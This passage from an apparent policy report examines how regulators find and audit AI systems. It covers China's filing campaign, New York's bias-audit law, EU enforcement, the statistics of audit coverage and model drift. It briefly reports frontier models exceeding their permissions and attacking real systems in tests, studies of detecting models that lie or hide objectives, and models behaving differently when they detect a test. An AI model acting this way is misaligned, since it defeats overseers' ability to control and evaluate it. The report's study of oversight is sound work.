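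A few cases did concern AI products. Several websites hosted agents whose profiles or conversations contained sexual material or other content harmful to minors. Operators that refused to correct this faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. Officials could establish the violation by reading the profile and chatting with the agent, without examining the training data or the model's internals. A campaign suits violations that are visible in this way, but a lending tool that scores women slightly lower than men would probably pass such an inspection.

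### Work passed to platforms and app stores

The CAC can act on this scale because companies do much of the checking. During the first phase, Huawei's app store added a check that generative AI apps had been filed and that their output was labelled. By September, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo were also retesting a sample of the apps already in their stores. This is close to Hadfield's registration plan, in which business customers would refuse any unregistered model. App stores have more leverage than most customers, because an app they reject loses access to millions of phones.

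Developers do some of the policing themselves. The CAC says Zhipu built a system to catch users who reverse their apparent intentions partway through a conversation, and DeepSeek added software that looks for manipulated samples as the company collects and prepares training data. Social networks such as Douyin and Weibo enlarged their databases of faces, voices and known violations so that their filters would catch more, according to Xinhua's English report *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

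Having companies search their own products requires few state resources, but it gives them a motive to please the regulator rather than to find out what is wrong. A platform that expects trouble for missing a banned video, but not for deleting a harmless one, will delete too many. It has no comparable reason to look for faults that officials have not asked about. The public sees at most a notice that a company has done a search. Platforms issued 46 such notices in the second phase.

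Provinces also differ in how they use the companies. In the first phase, Beijing's office combined platforms' self-checks with regular patrols, technical screening and follow-up of tips, and it promptly took down apps and accounts. Shanghai's office set separate requirements for different types of platform and guided them in improving their complaint channels. In the second phase, Beijing had platforms upgrade their filters to recognise new variants of banned material. Shanghai pressed them to carry out internal audits and gave the public a "knowledge pack" on the risks of AI apps.

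On this evidence, Beijing relied more on direct detection and Shanghai more on the platforms' own procedures. The contrast is tentative, because the CAC gave each city only a sentence or two and Shanghai also stepped up action against accounts. The CAC described first-phase work in five places and reported on-site supervision of companies only in Guangdong. Zhejiang, where Alibaba has its headquarters, came closest to auditing. Its office looked at how well models screened content and how secure their training data was, and had companies repeat tests after making corrections.

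### What filing leaves out

The bank from the loan example would probably not have to file its tool in China, because the tool's users are loan officers and a credit score has no obvious power to stir up public opinion. The general-purpose model underneath might well be on the list. The bank's decisions may still fall under other Chinese laws, but the filing system would give officials no reason to examine them.

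Some people in the industry told Bit Wise that officials interpret "public-facing" broadly and include certain products meant only for business customers. Business products still face much lower hurdles, and Bit Wise suggests that companies may sell to businesses first, or launch abroad while they wait for a decision. A strict rule for public chatbots could therefore move some AI into markets where the regulator sees less of it.

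Downloadable models are even harder to track. Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 per cent of worldwide downloads over the past year, ahead of American ones at 15.8 per cent, according to research reported by ifeng. A firm that downloads such a model and runs it on its own computers needs no app store or platform, so the companies that carry out checks for the CAC would not come across it.

Filed services can also change after officials have tested them. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to the details of only one of more than 1,200 filed services. Companies surely updated far more models than that. Bit Wise found signs that the CAC stays in touch with companies after launch, so officials may learn of some updates informally, but those updates don't appear on the public list.

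Experts inside the Chinese system openly acknowledge this weakness. Hu Naying works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute whose tests found that some frontier models would, under certain conditions, exceed their permissions and attack real systems. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu writes that a single evaluation can't cover what happens after a model is updated, connected to new tools or given wider permissions. An agent's misbehaviour may be hidden among many normal operations, so reading its final answers is not enough. Hu wants new evaluations after every major change, and says that methods for checking systems during development and monitoring them in use still need work.

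In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry likewise said that current testing frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance, and began to build a benchmark covering 31 risks (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark will test for fairness, privacy and robustness as well as acceptable content. When work on it began, nearly a thousand services had completed the national filing without being tested against it. The centre is recruiting companies to help design the benchmark, so some may write tests that their own models have to pass.

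## How many AI systems inspectors can find and reach

Much of the disagreement among the four views about what a state should do depends on four questions of fact. How many of the AI systems in use can inspectors find and examine? What can an audit show once they have access? Can people, or other AI systems, check such a large number of automated decisions? Does it matter whether the state is a democracy or an autocracy? The question of reach comes first because inspectors cannot examine a system they don't know exists.

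### The arithmetic of coverage

Coverage is the share of systems in use that auditors examine within a given period. The time needed to audit every system once is

*years = (N × h) / (I × w)*

where *N* is the number of systems, *h* the hours each audit takes, *I* the number of inspectors and *w* the hours each inspector can spend on audits in a year. Suppose a country has 50,000 AI systems that make or prepare important decisions, an audit takes 300 hours, and 100 inspectors have 1,500 hours a year each. The job requires 15 million hours and the inspectors supply 150,000 a year, so they need 100 years. They complete 500 audits a year, which is coverage of 1 per cent.

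These inputs are only illustrative. Changing one at a time gives very different answers:

| Change | Years to audit every system once |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1,000 inspectors instead of 100 | 10 |
| 30 hours per audit instead of 300 | 10 |
| 1,000 hours per audit | 333 |
| 10,000 systems instead of 50,000 | 20 |
| 500,000 systems | 1,000 |

A thousand inspectors would be about 25 times the staff of the AI Office's safety unit. A shorter audit of 30 hours might be enough to compare a bank's approval rates for men and women if its records are in order, but it would not be enough to find out why the rates differ. METR's eleven-week study of a single question at Anthropic took roughly 1,000 hours of work.

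The number of systems depends partly on what counts as one. If the 50,000 are copies of 500 vendor products, 100 inspectors could audit every product in a year, but they would not see the cut-off score each bank had chosen. The formula also assumes that nothing changes while the inspectors work. If the number of systems grows by 10 per cent a year, 5,000 new ones appear in the first year, while the inspectors audit 500. If an audit is valid for only a year, at most 1 per cent of systems have a current one at any time.

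Workplace inspectors have long worked with similar numbers. The AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions, has estimated in recent years that the federal safety agency would need more than 180 years to visit every workplace under its authority once. The agency therefore concentrates on dangerous trades, serious accidents and complaints. Its inspectors can also see a building site from the street, which gives them an advantage over inspectors of AI systems.

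According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Worker Protection Metrics*, its labour office had 13 investigators among 43 staff at the end of 2025 and closed 471 investigations that year. That is 36 per investigator, or about 41 hours per investigation if each investigator worked 1,500 hours that year without help. At this pace, 100 inspectors would take about 14 years to get through the 50,000 AI systems. That estimate is optimistic because a model is harder to check than a payroll, the office also had 18 lawyers, and 365 of the 471 cases ended in an administrative closure, for reasons such as weak evidence or a complainant who stopped replying.

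### New York City's bias-audit law

The same department has enforced the city's Local Law 144 of 2021 since 5 July 2023, and that law provides the best evidence on reach. It covers automated tools that employers and employment agencies use to decide whom to hire or promote. An employer with such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and race, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that lasts all year could cost up to $547,500.

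The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

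Employers also judge for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer may therefore need an audit for a tool that another employer can use without one.

Early research showed how much this discretion matters. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13.

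The students could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. An employer with no report on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or might have posted the report somewhere obscure. It might also have paid for an audit and kept the result private, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers who comply but not those who fail to. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which may be because the tools were fair or because employers with worse results did not publish them.

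Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, but only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had audits among them. An industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often ranks or screens applicants automatically. The difference is too large to give much confidence that the law reaches most of the tools it was written for, although it does not measure lawbreaking, since some of the software falls outside the law and not every company hires in New York.

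Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the 116 audits, because the city keeps no public collection of them. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the old results. One report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy.

The audits they did find were often incomplete. Some used test data instead of real applicants' records, and many lacked the sex or race of some applicants, which can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 43 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.86. If another 20 rejected applicants did not state their sex and all were women, the true rate for women is 43 out of 120, and the ratio falls to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues found that tools could often breach the four-fifths rule, which sets a minimum ratio of 0.8, once such missing data was taken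 into account.

### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the department's first two years of enforcing the law. The Comptroller called its enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations when they reviewed the same companies.

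The 32 companies were also unusually compliant. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the names came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of companies with public audits. The department's review therefore left out employers that had not published audits, where violations are probably more common.

The department relied on complaints for the rest. It received two complaints in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a seller of compliance documents. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) says only that there were "very few". In 2025, the department received 2,494 complaints under its other worker-protection laws.

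Poor administration explains part of the difference. Of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline, 75 per cent never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. But better call handling would not solve the whole problem, because a delivery worker knows when a week's pay is missing, while a rejected applicant usually does not know that a tool gave them a low score or that it scored other people differently.

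The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the department had hardly looked for violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

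Sources disagree about whether the department can investigate on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* describes a law that gives it no such power, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The department did review 32 companies without waiting for complaints, but reading audits on public websites takes no legal power. Officials would probably have to compel an employer that publishes no audit to disclose what tools it uses.

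Enforcement may now be changing. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. At first Levine concentrated on other matters. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), a law firm's survey from April, covers hidden fees, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay but does not mention the bias-audit law. By November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and reported that it had more money, more staff and a new data division. Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing city laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The department is better equipped than it was, but none of this shows that it has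 begun to look for employers that publish nothing.

Other states have imposed lighter duties on employers. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires employers to tell applicants and staff about their tools, not to audit the tools. Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions since January 2026 and also requires notice, though it has postponed the detailed rules. Notices cost little and may prompt more complaints, but they give officials no test results to examine.

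### Governments' own systems, and models nobody tracks

A government should be able to find its own AI systems easily, since it pays for them. New York City requires its agencies to report every year on tools that make or support decisions affecting the public. The latest list, for 2025, has 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). Some of that increase may come from better reporting.

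In a follow-up to a 2023 audit, the State Comptroller found that New York City still had no full inventory of its AI tools as of April 2026 and relied on agencies to report their own, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The City Council has ordered the creation of an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess these tools and take public complaints. The office was due by June, and by late summer City Hall had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing about the office's work. In 2025 the Comptroller found that the state government had no effective framework for governing AI in its agencies.

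Federal agencies have also had trouble listing their own AI systems. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the AI inventories of 20 agencies. The inventories listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 of the 20 had gaps or errors, even though the agencies had orders to make the lists and access to their own purchasing records. A regulator trying to list private companies' AI systems starts without such orders or access to the companies' purchasing records.

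Downloadable models are even harder to count. When a company rents a model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer has a customer account and usage records that a regulator could request. If the company instead downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer generally receives no record of how it is used. If the bank in the loan example replaced its rented model with a downloaded one, the downloaded model's developer would not know that the bank was using it to help decide who gets credit.

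Download figures are a poor guide to how many AI systems are in use. A bank can download a model once and copy it to every branch, while a software team's automated tests may download the same model hundreds of times. Users can also retrain a model and give it a new name. Officials can find these renamed systems only by asking the organisations that use them or searching those organisations' computers.

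### National authorities in the EU

The EU's AI Act leaves most checks on high-risk systems to the member states. Their market surveillance authorities can monitor systems remotely, order corrections and impose fines. Each country had until 2 August 2025 to choose its authorities and a single point of contact. By March 2026 the Commission's list of contacts covered eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The list in the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* also has eight entries, and marks those of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting final adoption.

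The typical country was late, but this list probably understates how far countries had got. Denmark and Finland have no entry on it, yet both had a national AI law by April 2026, according to Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (2026). Italy was the only other country with such a law, and nine more had proposals for one.

In Cullen International's survey, most countries that had chosen or proposed authorities planned to divide the work among several. Nine, including Germany and the Netherlands, had given enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators. Telecoms regulators already employ engineers, but they have little reason to know how banks lend or how hospitals set priorities. Dividing the work brings in people who do know, but it also spreads a country's few AI specialists across several offices. The Act requires these authorities to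 have enough qualified staff but doesn't specify a number.

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts, now start on 2 August 2028. Countries can use the delay to recruit staff, but companies will also put more systems into service before the duties start. Most existing systems will be covered only if their design changes significantly, so companies have a reason to launch before the deadline and change the design as little as possible afterwards. The delay may therefore increase the number of systems that inspectors can find but cannot hold to the new rules.

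The Commission expects enforcement to depend on complaints from individuals. New York's experience suggests that few applicants will complain unless they know that an AI system assessed them and where to send a complaint.

### Audits in the Global South

Outside the richest countries, auditors reach very few systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, found fewer than 20 published outside audits and assessments from the past ten years that covered AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. In Latin America's public sector alone, researchers have documented 234 algorithms. Even if every audit had covered a different one of these, more than nine in ten would have had no audit. The researchers who documented them often could not tell which agency ran an algorithm or whether it was still in use.

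Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for the Eticas Foundation, which carries out such audits, so they stand to gain from demand for them. They also know of audits that outsiders could not count. In March 2020 Eticas delivered an audit of a national system that scores 3.9 million children for risk of harm, using 280 pieces of information about them. The auditors found that in practice the system detected poverty, and that it frequently scored children who had not been in its training data. The report remains unpublished, so it does little for the families concerned. An audit of a national job-matching system is also unpublished. A count of published audits therefore understates how many systems auditors have reached.

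Auditors can also know exactly where a system is and still fail to examine it because they lack legal power, not technical skill. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, which the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records across databases. It was refused access and published its method and human rights findings instead. In Buenos Aires, a court hearing a lawsuit ordered technical examinations of a facial recognition system that police could legally use only to look for fugitives. The examiners found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional.

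Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the shortage of audits is fundamentally a funding problem, because auditors appear where someone pays for them. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than 0.5 per cent, or at most about $21 million, for oversight and governance. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and charities to make independent evaluation a condition of funding for AI projects. A funder can insist on access before a system exists, which avoids the problem Amnesty had. But this would miss systems that governments or companies pay for themselves, and a funder may not want to publicise the failure of its own project.

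### Choosing what to inspect

If inspectors can examine only 1 per cent of systems a year, it matters a great deal which ones they choose. One approach is to sort systems by risk, as the AI Act does, and leave most of them alone. If 2,000 of the 50,000 systems are high-risk, the 100 inspectors could audit each of those once every four years.

Sorting by risk depends on putting each system in the right group, and the people who know a system best would usually have to pay for its audit. New York's employers had the same discretion over how to classify their systems. A system's risk group can also change with its use. An employer might buy a program to summarise application letters, then gradually begin to reject anyone whose summary looks weak. Inspectors who follow a risk list also look for the harms its drafters expected, so a new kind of harm in a supposedly safe system could continue for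 years.

Random selection can reveal such surprises. The accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on its size, not on the share of systems it covers. If inspectors audit 500 systems at random and find that 20 per cent break a rule, the standard error is

*√(0.2 × 0.8 / 500) ≈ 0.018*

and the true figure for all 50,000 probably lies between 16.5 and 23.5 per cent. A government could learn this in one year, although auditing everything would take a century. It would also have a baseline for judging whether things improve, which neither New York's 32 reviews nor China's campaign totals can supply. This assumes that the audits themselves are accurate.

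Random audits are poor at finding rare dangers. If ten of 50,000 systems have a catastrophic fault, 500 random audits have only about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors also spend most of their hours on systems with nothing wrong, and a 1 per cent chance of inspection deters few companies unless the penalty is very large.

Complaints cost the state least, because the people affected do the searching. But they miss unfair scores that nobody sees, and they tend to come from people with the time and confidence to complain, who may not be the ones an AI system treats worst. New York could improve its complaint system cheaply by training its helpline staff. It could also require employers to tell each rejected applicant that a tool was used in the decision, as well as notifying candidates beforehand.

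A compulsory register would give inspectors a list to choose from. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central collection of audits, which would have saved them most of those hundreds of hours. The AI Act will require providers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database, and public bodies to register their use of them. A private bank that only uses such a system does not have to register, so inspectors may learn from the database that a lending tool exists but not which banks rely on it. They could get many of those names by asking vendors for their customer lists, but not the name of a bank that built its own tool on a downloaded model.

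The systems on a register also come mainly from organisations that obey the law. To find the rest, officials can sample organisations instead of AI systems, because tax offices already know who the employers are. New York's department could choose 300 employers at random from payroll records and require each to explain how it screens applicants. If 40 per cent used a tool that the law covers, the citywide figure would probably be within six percentage points of that. Officials could then ask the employers in the sample that use such tools for their audits. This would show what share of covered employers fail to comply, which *Null Compliance* could not. It would still miss a recruiter who pastes applications into a chatbot without telling the employer.

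## What an audit can show about a model and its decisions

An inspector who has found an AI system and has the legal power to examine it must still decide how much access to request. Requesting full access can start a long dispute over trade secrets, but the evidence from too little access may not answer the inspector's question. Researchers have now measured how much access is enough for three kinds of audit.

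### Access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors with small neural networks called probes, which learned to carry out an audit task from the information they received. The researchers varied how far a probe's access reached into the model, how many queries it could make, and its size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

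| Task | Models audited | Queries | Size of probe (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | 500–200,000 | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect swapped answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model | 500–100,000 | Deeper access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100–3,000 per model | About 1,200–30,000 | Access to one internal layer |

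In the first task, the probe estimated a model's demographic parity gap. Access to the model's internals reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points if the probe was large enough to use them. The parity gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

In the second task, the developer cheated by taking the auditor's input and returning the model's answer to a similar input that gave the opposite result. A probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final yes or no scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the last internal layer another 0.06, and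 the first layer another 0.05. With all of this access, probes scored roughly 0.7, so their results would still be weak evidence for accusing a company of fraud.

The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right. Probes with 3,000 transcripts but no view of the internals scored 0.90. Probes with only 100 transcripts and one internal layer scored 0.92, and those with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers only in the model from the French company Mistral.

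More data can therefore replace access to the model when the auditor is measuring a pattern in genuine outputs. It usually replaces only part of that access when the auditor is looking for lies, and it cannot replace access when the outputs may be fake. An inspector who wants to compare the loan tool's scores for men and women should ask for more queries and records before asking for the model's weights.

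The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind of lie, two of the models' probes scored slightly below 0.5. More transcripts often made these results worse, and deeper access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probe learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar form of deception therefore can't count on more transcripts or deeper access to help.

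The first two tasks also used tiny models with five inputs and artificial data. For the first task, the researchers trained the probes on more than a thousand models whose true gaps they already knew, and no real auditor has such a collection. Some of the published curves show the best of the 64 runs, so an auditor who gets one attempt should expect worse results, but a better method might achieve more with the same resources. A regulator can use the numbers as a guide to which resource matters for which question, but shouldn't copy them into a rule.

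Researchers have argued over how much access auditors need. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued for more than black-box access, which only lets an auditor send queries and see the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treated black-box access as the necessary minimum and pointed out that it lets an auditor test the system actually in use. Both positions are sound, but for different tasks. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not.

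Deeper access also helps auditors find causes. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine an insurer whose AI system charges more in certain parts of town because it relies on old accident data from when many young drivers lived there. Test applications would reveal the higher prices but not the reason for them.

### What a clean result rules out

Many audits look for failures and find none. If a system fails with probability *p* on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

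*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses them all could still comply with about one such request in 170. The table applies the rule to a system that makes ten million decisions a day.

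| Tests without a failure | Failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 520 | About 1 in 170 | About 58,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

A computer can run three million tests, but someone also has to judge the answers. At a minute each, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 33 years for an inspector who works 1,500 hours a year. Software engineers ran into the same problem long ago. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on how many trials it takes to show that the chance of failure is very small.

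Kaur nevertheless objects to dismissing safety tests as worthless. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of requests or to 0.5 per cent. A test of 520 prompts that finds no harmful answers is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is good evidence for that rate. If the choice is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. The test therefore works for common harms but provides almost no evidence about rare ones, which include the catastrophes that worry governments most.

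Skilled attackers can test a model better than a fixed list of prompts can. In Kaur's illustration, a team succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed campaign by this team provides as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 prompts that test for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000 and don't trigger it. But if a team breaks into safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure provides no evidence of safety. Nobody has good estimates of these rates for real teams, so a report that experts "could not break" a model is hard to weigh.

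Auditors can also search where failures are likely. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculated that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value would take ten million random tests. They also found that failures cluster on certain inputs. When they tested an open model from OpenAI on versions of one school maths problem, about 82 per cent of its errors came on versions containing the fraction 2/7. By concentrating on such inputs and correcting for the uneven sampling, they needed up to 156 times fewer tests.

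This is a large saving, but maths problems have known answers and a fixed set of variations. The method also learns from failures it has already found, and the researchers left out cases where failures were too rare to study. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead estimates the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to each test query. It uses those small probabilities to forecast the worst behavior that a much larger number of users will encounter. The forecast assumes that the test queries resemble those users' queries.

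### How many people a bias test needs

An audit for bias compares rates, so its precision depends on how many people are in each group. Suppose a hiring tool selects 20 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women. The ratio is 0.8, exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule. An auditor who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none, needs this many people per group:

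*n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) / (0.20 − 0.16)² ≈ 1,440*

That is 2,880 applicants in all. With only 100 men and 100 women, the auditor would have the same chance of noticing a problem only if the women's rate were as low as about 7 per cent. Unequal groups increase the number of people needed, a problem that *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) was written partly to address. If the group with the lower rate makes up a tenth of applicants, the auditor needs about 7,500 people altogether. Differences in accuracy are no easier to find. In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025), 500 people per group were enough to reveal only large differences.

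Many employers have too few applicants for an audit to measure differences between groups precisely. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) contains a worked example of an audit with 92 men and 76 women. The tool gives above-median scores to 54.3 per cent of the men and 44.7 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.82. With so few people, the true difference could be anything from about 25 percentage points in the men's favour to 5 in the women's. The example also splits the applicants by sex and race together, and one of the resulting groups has only four people, so a single score can change its ratio drastically.

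Small groups also produce false alarms. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of New York's published audits, always in comparisons that involved race. Some of these ratios probably reflect real bias, but an audit that compares a dozen or more small groups is likely to produce a low ratio by chance. The federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), warn against relying on small numbers and let officials consider results from a longer period or from similar uses elsewhere.

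Gaps in the data on race and sex affected 83 per cent of the New York audits, and they add another kind of uncertainty, which having more applicants doesn't reduce. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 in the extreme case where everyone with missing details belonged to the group in question. The share was 28 per cent under the milder assumption that these people were distributed like the others. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine disclosures that would help readers judge such results, none of which requires an institution to collect new data.

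An auditor who can query the tool directly can get around the shortage of applicants by submitting thousands of invented applications, changing only the name or sex. This shows whether the tool reacts to sex itself. Finding out whether women actually do worse still requires real applicants, because the tool may penalise something more common among women, such as a career break.

### Why results expire

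A small employer could follow the federal guidelines and wait until it has enough applicants for the comparison. With 1,000 applicants a year, half of them women, that would take just under three years. By then the company behind the model may have replaced it several times, and the audit would average the results of tools that no longer exist.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how quickly this happens by having language models from five companies decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much. Only the founders' gender, origin and university varied. Facchini ran the test once in September 2025 and twice in autumn 2026, with 248,400 queries in all. The first round included four models. By the second round, their makers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference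 for graduates of elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of what it had been.

Every model in every round, including the successors of the retired models, gave more money to founders from elite universities. The size and form of this preference changed, and in one successor it had more effect on whether the model invested than on how much. A regulator could therefore have relied on the 2025 audit a year later for the direction of the bias, but not for a number to compare with a legal threshold. The evidence comes from one invented investment task, and other biases may be less stable.

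Facchini separates two causes. In version drift, the company keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example by adjusting safety filters or default settings. In product drift, it puts a different model behind the same name or removes the old one. The bank in the loan example might not notice either. Companies promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, in documents they could edit. In the two cases Facchini could check, they missed their own deadlines.

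A fixed period of validity, such as the one year that New York's audits last, is easy to enforce. But if the model changes in the second week, the outdated audit still counts for the rest of the year, and an audit of an unchanged model expires anyway. Gerchick and colleagues found that the published audits often lacked a version number, so readers could not tell whether a different result in 2024 came from a different tool.

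### One model in two products

Even a new audit result for one product can also fail to apply to another built on the same model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job applicants whose names suggested different races and sexes. Two versions of their experiment resemble products that two vendors might build on one model.

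The first product has short instructions, including a warning not to discriminate. When it ran on Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, its interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about 2 percentage points. The second product uses the same model and warning, but its instructions add the employer's name and location, and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The difference rose to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. An auditor who tested the model only in the first product would have passed it and missed a serious problem for the employer using the second.

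Other changes had unexpected effects. Three leading commercial models of the time developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given the Meta description and asked for a yes-or-no answer. The gap disappeared when they were told to reason first, and came back when the instructions also said to accept only the top tenth of candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of a job advert can also trigger bias. Even a perfect audit of the model inside the loan tool would therefore not settle whether the bank's own use of it is biased.

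Some findings carry over from one setting to another. In the experiments by Karvonen and Marks, whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a preference for women in five models given Japanese CVs, even after an explicit instruction to ignore name and gender. A repair to the model can also carry over. Karvonen and Marks found and neutralised the internal signals that corresponded to race and sex, which kept the gap below 2.5 points in every setting they tried.

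The developer's audit can also cover matters that no deployer could check, such as the security of the weights or whether the model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. The bank can use it mainly as a list of known faults to test for in the finished tool. A clean result from the developer is less useful, because a fault may appear only when the model is given the vendor's instructions.

Test cases that differ from real ones cause the same problem within a single product. A vendor may test a loan tool on complete, tidy applications, while real applicants leave boxes empty and attach the wrong documents. New York lets employers without enough records use test data to audit hiring tools, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits there in which a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

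### Checking a single decision

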